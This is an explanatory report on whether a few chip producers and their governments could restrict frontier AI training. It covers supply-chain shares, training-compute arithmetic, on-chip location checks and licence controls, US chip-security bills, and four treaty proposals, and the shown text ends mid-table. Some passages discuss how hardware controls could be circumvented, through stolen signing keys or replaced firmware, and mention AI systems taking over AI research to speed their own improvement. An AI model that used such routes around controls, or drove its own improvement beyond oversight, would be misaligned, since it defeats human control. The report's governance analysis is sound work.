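# Whether a few chip producers can restrict frontier AI training by agreement

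## The few firms that make chips for frontier AI

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. Developers of the most capable AI systems need very large numbers of specialised processors, or AI chips, and a handful of firms in a few countries make nearly all of them. The United States already uses this dependence when it restricts which chips its firms may sell to China. Researchers have drafted international agreements that would go further and limit the development of more capable systems everywhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of these drafts and finds that they rely mostly on controlling hardware.

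*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) explains why chips are easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Building a system takes data, algorithms and compute (the computing work, or the chips that do it). Anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can copy it and pass it on. Officials can count chips and stop them at a border, and a data centre with thousands of chips draws a great deal of power. Because so few firms make the chips, a rule that binds those firms reaches almost everyone who buys from them. Sastry and colleagues concede that better algorithms get the same capability from less compute, and that controls give buyers a reason to evade them.

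### What a frontier training run takes

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of numbers called weights. During training, software runs data through the network, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. Frontier training means training models that match or exceed the capability of the best existing ones.

Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The total grows with the number of weights, the volume of data and the number of times the training reuses that data. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish FLOP from FLOP/s, which measures hardware speed in operations per second.

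A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a round number for illustration, would take one chip about 7,900 years (2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds) if the chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages in training. A hundred thousand such chips would finish in 29 days if coordinating them took no time, and ten thousand would take about 290 days. A developer willing to wait longer can therefore use fewer chips, so a limit on total FLOP does not by itself limit the number of chips.

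The chips also have to work together. Each does part of the calculation, and they must combine their results before the next round of adjustments can begin. Developers usually put them in one large data centre, as Sastry and colleagues note, because communication over longer distances wastes time.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks AI hardware, divides each chip's rated number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each rated about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Actual performance can differ from the rating, and for most of Epoch AI's sales estimates, the top of the uncertainty range is about twice the bottom.

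### From lithography machines to chip designs

The chain starts with lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The latest chips have features so small that their makers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only one that sells EUV machines. In *Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure*, a background note for the OECD, Jackson and Hogg (2025) report that the other large lithography firms, Nikon and Canon, have no working EUV product. ASML itself depends on specialised suppliers. It has bought several of them and owns 24.9% of the Carl Zeiss subsidiary that makes its optical parts.

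ASML's machines go to fabrication plants, or fabs. The leading firm there is Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures chips to other firms' designs. The size of its lead depends on which chips are counted. TSMC had 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking in April to June 2026, according to figures from the market research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung followed with 5.9% and China's SMIC with 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those percentages include chips for phones and laptops. For the most advanced chips alone, Jackson and Hogg cite an estimate of 90%, and for AI chips they cite TSMC's own leadership, which claimed 99% in 2024. The 99% figure is the relevant one for frontier training, but it is old and comes from an interested party.

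Samsung and Intel are the most likely alternatives to TSMC. Samsung has sought orders for custom AI chips, and Intel has reportedly begun large-scale production of its most advanced chips in the United States after a $32 billion investment. If TSMC's claim was right, neither had won much AI work by 2024.

TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that mounts a processor and its memory close together on a shared base so data can pass quickly between them. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that no other firm can yet match TSMC's process, known as CoWoS, in volume or in the proportion of output that is usable. There is little public data on each firm's share of advanced packaging.

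The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Three firms make it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix's HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives estimated shares of HBM revenue for the second quarter of 2026 of 50% for SK Hynix, 33% for Samsung and 18% for Micron (the total is 101%, presumably because of rounding). These shares can change quickly. SK Hynix had held 58% one quarter earlier, and *Samsung strengthens its position in the HBM market in Q2 2026* (Shaik, 2026) reports, from Counterpoint Research's data, that Samsung gained twelve percentage points while both rivals lost share.

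Chip designers place the orders that set the other stages of production in motion. Nvidia accounted for 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major designers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google for 25.4%, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*. Jackson and Hogg put Nvidia's share at more than 80%, but they count only graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells, and leave out Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and other custom chips. Epoch AI's broader count is the better guide for an agreement on frontier training because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, leases TPUs as well as using GPUs.

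Among the smaller designers, AMD shipped 226,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025 (about 5% of the total), Amazon 221,000 (about 5%) and China's Huawei 132,000 (about 3%), according to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google's share may have risen since the spring. Josh You estimated in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that the computing power of TPUs shipped through Broadcom, Google's partner in making them, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

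| Stage | Suppliers and latest share | Home of the suppliers | One or several? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, 100% | Netherlands | One |
| Fabrication of AI chips | TSMC, 99% (its own claim, 2024) | Taiwan | One dominant |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, dominant (no share available) | Taiwan | One dominant |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% (Q2 2026) | South Korea, United States | Three |
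| Chip design | Nvidia 62.5%, Google 25.4% (Q2 2026); AMD 5%, Amazon 5%, Huawei 3% (Q4 2025) | United States, China | Several |

Cost keeps newcomers out. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia together spent almost $20 billion on research and development in 2024, by Jackson and Hogg's count, and a leading-edge fab takes years to build. If ASML or TSMC refused an order, the customer would have no comparable supplier for some time, but a customer refused by Micron could still try SK Hynix and Samsung.

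### Producers, states, owners and developers

"A few holders of compute" can mean chip producers, the states with legal power over them, the owners of installed chips, or AI developers. These groups want different things, and their conduct is more reliable evidence of this than their public statements.

Nvidia earns its money when it ships chips. Its data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the three months to July 2026. Its gross margin has run above 70%, so most of the value of a lost order is lost profit. Nvidia would like to sell to China, which is a large market. In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) described the company as preparing to export its H200 chip there, after tighter controls had interrupted its official sales of the weaker H20.

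The United States government, which has legal authority over Nvidia, imposed those controls against the company's commercial interest, evidently because it cared more about limiting China's access to computing power than about the sales. Elsewhere in the supply chain, the Netherlands has similar authority over ASML, Taiwan over TSMC, and South Korea over SK Hynix and Samsung.

Oracle buys chips, installs them in data centres and rents out the computing power. It has signed a $300 billion deal to supply OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Oracle needs tenants who pay, but whether they train new models or answer customers' questions with old ones should matter much less to it. A halt in chip production could even benefit owners whose chips are already installed, because scarcity would raise rents.

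Anthropic, an AI developer, wants plenty of compute on good terms. It rents most of its compute from Google and Amazon and runs Claude on four kinds of chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when chip designers had sold roughly 20 million in total.

Five very large American cloud and internet companies, or "hyperscalers", owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. They are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power that they rent abroad. The US government therefore has legal power over nearly all the main chip owners, whereas an agreement among chip producers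 would need at least four of them.

Some firms belong to several groups. Google designs TPUs, owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute and trains its own Gemini models, so if it promised to limit its chip output, it would largely be restricting itself. Shareholdings and contracts also link firms in different groups. ASML owns a stake in Mistral, a French AI developer. Nvidia has invested in CoreWeave, a cloud company, and has agreed, through 2032, to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave cannot sell.

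### Why a shared interest in restraint may not produce it

Suppose two parties, A and B, would both be better off if neither pushed frontier training forward than if both did. They promise each other to hold back. Each can keep the promise or cheat. The table shows what each outcome is worth to them, in arbitrary units.

| | B holds back | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
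| **A cheats** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by cheating. A therefore does better by cheating whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both cheat and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. The result holds for any numbers that rank the outcomes in the same order, with cheating alone best, then joint restraint, then joint cheating, and being the only one to hold back worst.

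An agreement works only if it changes the payoffs in the table, which a promise alone doesn't do. It could, for instance, add a penalty for cheating. With these payoffs, a penalty of more than 2 is enough if it is certain, because it reduces the reward for cheating alone to below 3 and the reward for joint cheating to below 0. If inspectors catch only half of all cheating, the penalty has to exceed 4. Small groups are thought to have an advantage here because each member can watch the others more closely.

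The table may fit some pairs of parties in the groups above and not others. A state that believes more capable AI would endanger everyone, including its builder, might value cheating alone at 2 instead of 5. It would then willingly hold back as long as it trusted its rival to do the same. If the memory makers SK Hynix and Samsung both refuse to supply chips for frontier training, both lose sales, and it is unclear whether this joint restraint would benefit either of them unless someone compensates them or the shortage raises their prices. ASML has no rival in EUV machines, so no competitor can take the orders it refuses, but it could still be tempted to break a promise for its customers' money.

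## Deciding what chip producers can limit

The parties to an agreement must first decide what to restrict. They could limit how many AI chips producers make, who may buy them, what the chips can do, or how people use them after installation. Producers have a good deal of control over new chips but almost none over installed ones, which are the chips used for training.

| Limit on | Who controls it | Effect on frontier training |
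|---|---|---|
| Number of chips made | Chip producers and the states that govern them | Slower growth after a year or two |
| Who may buy them | Chip designers, and states through export controls | Soon for a buyer with few chips, little for one that has many or can rent |
| What new chips can do | Chip designers, and states through export controls | Gradual, as new chips come to outnumber old ones |
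| Use of installed chips | Chip owners and AI developers, and the states that govern them | Within days |

A production limit would act on the narrowest part of the supply chain. Koopmanschap and Barten think a complete halt is technically feasible because so few plants are involved. But chips already sold would keep working, and the number in operation would rise for a while, since chips are delivered weeks or months before they start running, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A halt at ASML would take longer to have an effect, because TSMC could keep printing chips with the lithography machines it already has, at least while ASML's staff kept servicing them. American legislators have considered using this dependence on servicing against China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that one bill would have banned servicing of restricted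 machines, and that its drafters have since softened the ban to a permit requirement.

Chip designers choose whose orders to accept, and a state can overrule them with an export control, a rule on which foreign buyers may receive which goods. Refusing a sale hurts a buyer that has few chips and needs many, but it has little effect for some months on a developer that already has a large stock. A developer that rents its chips doesn't buy from the producer, so the producer has no sale to refuse.

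Designers also decide how fast a chip calculates and exchanges data with other chips. To comply with American export limits, Nvidia has already designed two weaker chips, the H800 and H20, and AMD has designed the MI308X. Limiting new chips this way does not slow those already sold.

A data centre's operator, the developer, or a state with legal power over either can stop a training run the same day. Drafters of international agreements seem to have recognised this. Of the eight drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two would cap chip production and three would control exports of AI chips, but all eight include some check on how owners use their chips.

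### How much training the existing chips allow

Production and sales add to a stock of chips, and developers train on the stock. A worked example shows how much difference this makes.

The largest training run with a published estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cited this estimate from Epoch AI in September 2025, and Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run a year later. A chip with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that achieves 40% of it in practice, roughly what an H100 sustains in training, completes about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days. Finishing the run in that time would take about 145,000 such chips.

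Koopmanschap and Barten write that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, citing Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows that this figure counts H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. H100-equivalents are the right unit for this calculation, since 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is close to the H100's rated speed with 16-bit numbers. A stock of 20.2 million could therefore support about 140 training runs of Grok 4's size at once.

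That figure is an upper bound on the compute in operation at the end of 2025, because not every chip sold was running by then. Epoch AI roughly estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, depending on how long installation takes. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the past year's growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold, which would bring the total stock to about 52 million at the end of 2026. A ​second calculation gives about 54 million. The stock tripled in 2025, so buyers must have added about 13.5 million that year, and Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, which would mean additions of about 34 million in 2026.

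| Pool of chips | H100-equivalents | Runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at once |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known data centre (New Carlisle, which Amazon built for Anthropic) | 0.7 million | 5 |
| Chips OpenAI used, end of 2025 | 1.7 million | 12 |
| Chips probably operating, end of 2025 | 12–16 million | 83–111 |
| Chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20.2 million | 140 |
| Chips sold by the end of 2026 (extrapolated) | 52 million | 360 |

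The row for a single data centre is the most informative, because the chips in a training run have to work closely together. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, made a similar calculation for one site and a smaller, older model, and also found that the site could do many runs. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

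The size of the run is the less certain of the two inputs. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so one may well have used more than Grok 4 did without disclosing it. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A run five times the size of Grok 4's would need about 723,000 chips for 100 days, and the extrapolated stock for 2026 would be enough for 72 such runs at once. However, Epoch AI understands that major developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which would halve the chips needed per run because an H100 processes them about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers.

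In practice, nobody could use the whole stock for such runs. The same chips serve customers, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that experiments and other preparatory work take most of what developers spend on research computing. But the margin is wide enough that none of these corrections changes the result. If every producer had stopped selling chips at the end of 2025, developers could have kept training at the existing scale for as long as their chips lasted, which is generally several years.

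A halt in chip sales would eventually limit the growth of training runs. Suppose the largest run kept growing fivefold a year from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and always took 100 days. It would need 723,000 chips after one year, 3.6 million after two and 18 million after three. OpenAI's 1.7 million chips would be enough after one year but not after two. After three years, a single run would need nearly every chip sold by the end of 2025. Developers could delay the shortage by training for longer, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. Training for nine months instead of 100 days would cut the number of chips needed by a factor of 2.7, which would delay the shortage by about seven months if runs kept growing fivefold a year.

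### Why the seller cannot tell

Ending all sales is slow and costs producers their whole business, so they might prefer to refuse only the sales that lead to frontier training. To do that, they would have to know which sales lead to it.

A producer can't tell from a chip alone whether it will be used to train a model or to run one. To answer a customer's question, a chip multiplies the input by the model's weights. Training uses the same multiplications, plus more to work out how each weight should change, so hardware that is good at one job is usually good at the other.

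A producer also can't determine from the buyer's name whether chips will be used for frontier training. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The big cloud companies rent chips to customers, supply their own AI laboratories and run products such as advertising systems, and Epoch AI cannot say which of these uses the most chips. Producers also sell some chips to firms that assemble servers, which may never use the chips themselves.

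A buyer who answers honestly about its plans can still change them. xAI used its Colossus 1 data centre for its own work until 2026, when it agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic. The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so it could hold two training runs the size of Grok 4's. Control of those chips passed from one frontier developer to another without any producer making a sale.

The size of an order is some evidence of what the chips are for. Nobody will train a frontier model on fifty chips, but a company that orders 150,000 might use them to train one, to run a chatbot with many users or, like Meta, to choose what appears in people's Instagram feeds.

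### Controls built into the chip

If a producer can't judge in advance how a chip will be used, it could try to keep some power over the chip afterwards. Designers and researchers have proposed several ways to do this, which differ in what the producer would gain.

Location checks would show where a chip is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a method based on timing. Modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically, by answering a challenge in a way that no other chip can. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the challenge and times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Guangzhou, some 2,500 kilometres away.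 An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but making it seem nearer would require extracting the chip's secret key and putting it in another device.

A licence that the owner must renew would let the producer stop a chip's work. A location check can't do that, and it doesn't reveal what the work is. The designer would program the firmware, the basic software built into the chip, to run the chip at full speed only with a valid licence. The licence is a small file that allows a set amount of computing or number of days, and it carries a digital signature that only the producer can create. The chip checks the signature, counts down the allowance, and stops or slows when it runs out. In the offline version, the owner can load a new file without connecting the chip to the internet. With 30-day licences, a 100-day training run would need three renewals, and a producer that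 learned of a forbidden run could end it within 30 days by refusing to renew the licence.

A producer would still have to learn that a prohibited training run was under way. It would want to be fairly sure before withholding the licence, because doing so also shuts down any legitimate service on the same chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) accordingly starts its monitoring of chips with the question of whether a chip is training a new model or running an existing one.

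A producer that holds the only key for signing licences could cheat by renewing a good customer's licence. Sastry and colleagues list multiparty control among the ways to prevent risky training runs. Applied to licences, this could mean that a chip accepts a licence file only if, say, two governments and the producer have all signed it. Any one of them could then block a run, which would help prevent cheating but would also worry data centre owners.

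Limiting the connections between chips avoids the need to judge individual training runs. A small group of chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. Suppose each group holds one copy of a model with a trillion weights. After each round of training, it has to send its adjustments to the other groups, which at two bytes per weight come to two terabytes. This takes two seconds over a connection that carries a terabyte per second, but 2,000 seconds over one that carries a gigabyte per second. At the slower speed, the transfers in a run of 50,000 rounds would take more than three years. Customers asking a model questions would hardly notice the limit, since a question and its answer are usually a few kilobytes of text. However, the limit's effect depends on the training method. Exchanging results only every thousand rounds would cut the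 total transfer time to about a day.

#### What works today

The cryptographic identity that location checks depend on is already in commercial use. The timing method has worked in a demonstration on H100s. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software can track where its processors are, and in late 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud companies to adopt the software. Renewable licences and connection limits designed to prevent training remain proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten find offline licensing in three of their eight drafts and restrictions on connection speed in five.

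According to Eastland, an industry group that includes Nvidia had objected that chip tracking was untested and possibly infeasible. The group's members had sales to protect, and it is hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible when Nvidia itself has a tracking product. The objection that tracking is untested is stronger. A cloud company that wants to stay on good terms with Nvidia will leave the tracking software alone, but a smuggler or a state running a secret project has the chip for years and can open it, probe it for the key or try to replace the firmware.

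Scher and colleagues seem to accept this point. Under their proposal, the coalition would still have to develop tamper-resistant controls on chips, and inspectors would have continuous physical access until those controls exist.

A remote shut-off has another security problem, which better engineering of individual chips wouldn't solve. Anyone who stole the signing key could license forbidden runs, and anyone who found a flaw in the licence check might be able to switch off data centres in many countries at once. Requiring several signatures makes a stolen key less useful but gives an attacker more ways to block a renewal.

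Some location checks could cover chips already sold if the owners cooperate, because H100s have the necessary identity feature. Connection limits in hardware could not cover these chips. If every new chip had such limits from today and the stock kept growing 2.6-fold a year, unrestricted chips would fall to 38% of the world's computing power after one year and 15% after two. Their number would stay the same, though, and the extrapolated stock for 2026 is enough for hundreds of runs of Grok 4's size. An agreement that halted production would not reduce the unrestricted share, because no restricted chips would be added.

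### Chip-security legislation in late 2026

American legislators have proposed location checks to stop chips from reaching China, a narrower purpose than limiting training. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026.

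Accounts of what the committee approved differ. According to the sponsors' summary in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would require the Commerce Department to set up location verification. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes a less strict bill that would not force firms to install tracking technology or a remote shut-off and would accept existing security practices. The department would have a year to write rules on reporting unauthorised movements of chips, and could waive some of them if they threatened American competitiveness.

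The version that reached the final negotiations in December could be read either way. As Eastland describes it, the department would have to require a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring" on advanced AI chips sent abroad. A firm might satisfy the inventory option with good records and regular counts, without changing the chip. The department's rules will therefore largely determine how much the law adds to producers' power.

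The measure was not yet law in early December 2026, but passage looked likely. Its supporters had attached it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, and on 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee became the last of the leaders involved to agree. Congress still had to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century, and the president had to sign it. The administration had given technical feedback on related measures without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution argued in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wanted the military spending.

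Two other bills in the same package set different limits. The Match Act would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, which would limit how many chips Chinese firms can make. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. It also has provisions to stop Chinese AI firms from renting remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate has separately passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, under which people who report illegal exports could receive 10 to 30% of the resulting fines.

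None of these bills would cap the size of a training run or require renewable licences or connection limits. The Chip Security Act applies only to exported chips. The five American hyperscalers own most of the world's AI compute, and whatever they keep in the United States would need no tracking.

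## Finding what a proposal assumes about the parties

An agreement among chip producers looks feasible partly because few parties would have to sign it, but having few parties helps only under certain conditions.

The economist Mancur Olson explained the advantage of small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a group shares a benefit, each member bears the full cost of its own contribution but gets only part of the resulting benefit. Suppose a member spends $10 on a contribution that produces $30 in benefits, shared equally. In a group of two, the contributor gets $15 back, so it gains $5 even if the other member does nothing. In a group of five, it gets $6 back and loses $4. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains enough to provide the benefit alone. In a slightly larger group, nobody gains that much, but members notice when one of them stops contributing,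 so they may still succeed if they organise. In large groups, he argued, people contribute only if someone forces them to or rewards them separately for it.

The two parties in the prisoner's dilemma above are the smallest possible group, and both cheat, because each loses more by holding back than it gains. Olson also saw a special difficulty for firms in a market. When firms cut output to raise prices, a firm that stays out can sell more at the higher price. The others therefore need nearly every producer to join, so the last to sign can demand a great deal.

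In *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985), the political scientists Robert Axelrod and Robert Keohane asked how states cooperate when no government stands above them. Much of their answer is reciprocity, where a state keeps its promise because the others will stop keeping theirs if it doesn't. Reciprocity requires that states can identify a cheater, can punish it without hurting everyone else, and have enough at stake to bother. All of this gets harder as the number of states grows. Cooperation also depends on how far governments believe their interests coincide and how much they care about future dealings. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) cites the article for the claim that rivals cooperate more easily when the shared stake is large and the players are few. Gan thinks a pause between the two leading AI powers would have both features, and tests such a pause formally.

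The chip supply chain meets these conditions unevenly. If ASML broke an agreement, the other parties could hardly punish it by refusing to buy its machines, because chipmakers everywhere would suffer. If a banned buyer were found with Nvidia chips, the culprit might be Nvidia, a server assembler, or a dealer.

### Restricting others and restricting oneself

The number of parties an agreement needs depends on whom it restricts. Suppliers can agree to withhold chips from outsiders while still supplying one another. They can also agree to limit what they themselves make or train, which is much more demanding.

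Today's export controls restrict countries other than those imposing them. According to Belfield (2024), *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the controls began in October 2022 largely as an American measure, and allies joined later. In Olson's terms, the United States wanted the result enough to start providing it alone, though it still needed the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea to make the controls effective. A supplier in such an arrangement loses some customers but keeps the rest, and its own country's AI developers benefit if a foreign rival runs short of chips.

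A state that restricts its own AI training gives up what it is competing for, and anyone who cheats or stays out gets ahead of those who comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They expect the next developer to catch up in perhaps a couple of years if the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere. One capable holdout can therefore undo the agreement, much as in Olson's case of firms that cut output. The United States and its allies have restricted chip sales to China for four years, but this is weak evidence that they would restrict their own training.

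Four proposals structure an agreement in very different ways, but states would sign all of them. None requires Nvidia, TSMC or ASML to sign, so the producers' part is to carry out what their governments have agreed.

### Chips in return for regulation

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, models his Secure Chips Agreement on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under its Article III, members may not export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that do not comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield proposes a similar agency for AI. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that regulate frontier training to the agency's standards.

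The signatories that matter are the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, because the chip supply chain runs through them. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. He sets no training cap, but he uses a figure of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which governments were then starting to apply extra scrutiny to a training run, and he expects it to rise. He doesn't specify how many chips make a "large quantity".

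A state may buy chips only while it complies. Belfield believes this penalty will hurt because new generations of chips arrive so quickly that a state relying on a stockpile would soon be unable to compete at the frontier. That is right about the frontier, but a state that already had a large stock of chips would feel the penalty only slowly.

The penalty also works best against importers. If the United States broke the rules, Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off an ally that both rely on for defence. The agreement in its final form would forbid members to use their chips for "excessively risky" training, but its enforcement is aimed at outsiders.

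*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) starts from the same group of countries and offers outsiders more. The title refers to Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which promised to share peaceful nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, and most states willing to accept these commitments could join. O'Keefe leaves open whether China should be among them.

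The proposal contains no FLOP figure. O'Keefe considers the content of the safety standards unsettled and suggests starting with pre-deployment tests for specific dangerous capabilities. A model that does not show such capabilities would fall outside the agreement. The developer has already trained the model by the time it is tested, so this kind of rule limits release more directly than training.

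Members that would gain little from AI by default could receive cheap access to models, computing capacity for running them, or cash. A member that violates the agreement risks expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software. O'Keefe sees a danger in combining benefits with expulsion, because a state might collect its benefits, leave, and keep the chips and model weights it had received. The form of the benefit therefore matters, since a supplier can withdraw online access to a model the same day but cannot recover weights from a foreign government's own servers.

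O'Keefe's proposal also restricts others, at least at first, when he expects it could resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated their export controls during the Cold War. The proposal's promise of domestic regulation adds some self-restraint, but each government would write and enforce most of its own rules.

### Limits that the leading states accept

The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would bind the leading states themselves. It is meant to prevent artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until someone knows how to build it safely. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would try to bring in every country. Both would sit on its executive council, which could later admit others.

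Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Grok 4's estimated training compute was 500 times the upper limit, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the limit. Existing models could stay in use. Better algorithms could still make AI more capable within these limits, so the draft would also restrict research on such algorithms, a restriction that no chip producer could enforce.

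A separate rule would forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the sustained speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, they would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. Reaching 10²⁴ in 100 days would require about 290 chips. Eighteen unmonitored groups of 16 would supply that many for roughly $9 million, but they would have to train one model together without losing time.

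The United States and China would each get assurance that the other had stopped. Scher and colleagues suggest offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Those that refused or cheated could face sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if it had to. In an earlier talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher discussed destroying infrastructure as one possible measure.

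Plan A would let AI advance further. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit, released the plan on 9 July 2026, and that its six authors include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan is a scenario, a year-by-year story of the future, which AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* offers as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Gan's summary, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029, pause frontier development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040.

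Plan A sets a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate until the pause. 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes the central prohibition as a ban on rapid "intelligence explosions", in which AI systems take over AI research and speed up their own improvement. Developers would have to publish how they train their models, and companies in several countries could catch up with the leaders. The agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain.

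Scott Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, but in *Introducing Plan A*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he gives only his own opinion. He says these other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth, though he doesn't think the plan strictly needs them.

Chip production continues under Plan A, so if the deal collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Kokotajlo therefore wants each side to be able to punish a breach by destroying the data centres that the other has built since the deal. Each side could hold a remote kill switch for the other's data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where an attack on the buildings would be less likely to start a world war.

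Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that such exposed data centres could make a crisis worse. A government that feared losing its own might seize or sabotage the other side's first, and a false alarm could lead to the rapid destruction of the data centres. Friedman also complains that the plan treats the host countries merely as convenient locations. Their governments would have to agree to host data centres that two stronger powers had arranged to destroy.

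Both plans restrict the parties that lead them. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* calls Plan A an arms control deal at the most basic level, and that description also fits the draft by Scher and colleagues. Each plan also places controls on outsiders to keep anyone from overtaking the states that have stopped or slowed down.

### Five assumptions compared

The table shows what each proposal states or assumes about five things that an agreement on chips seems to need.

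| Assumption | Belfield | O'Keefe | Scher and colleagues | Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply stays concentrated | "Unlikely to change for the foreseeable future" | In doubt if China builds its own supply chain | True now, less likely with delay | A few designers and factories |
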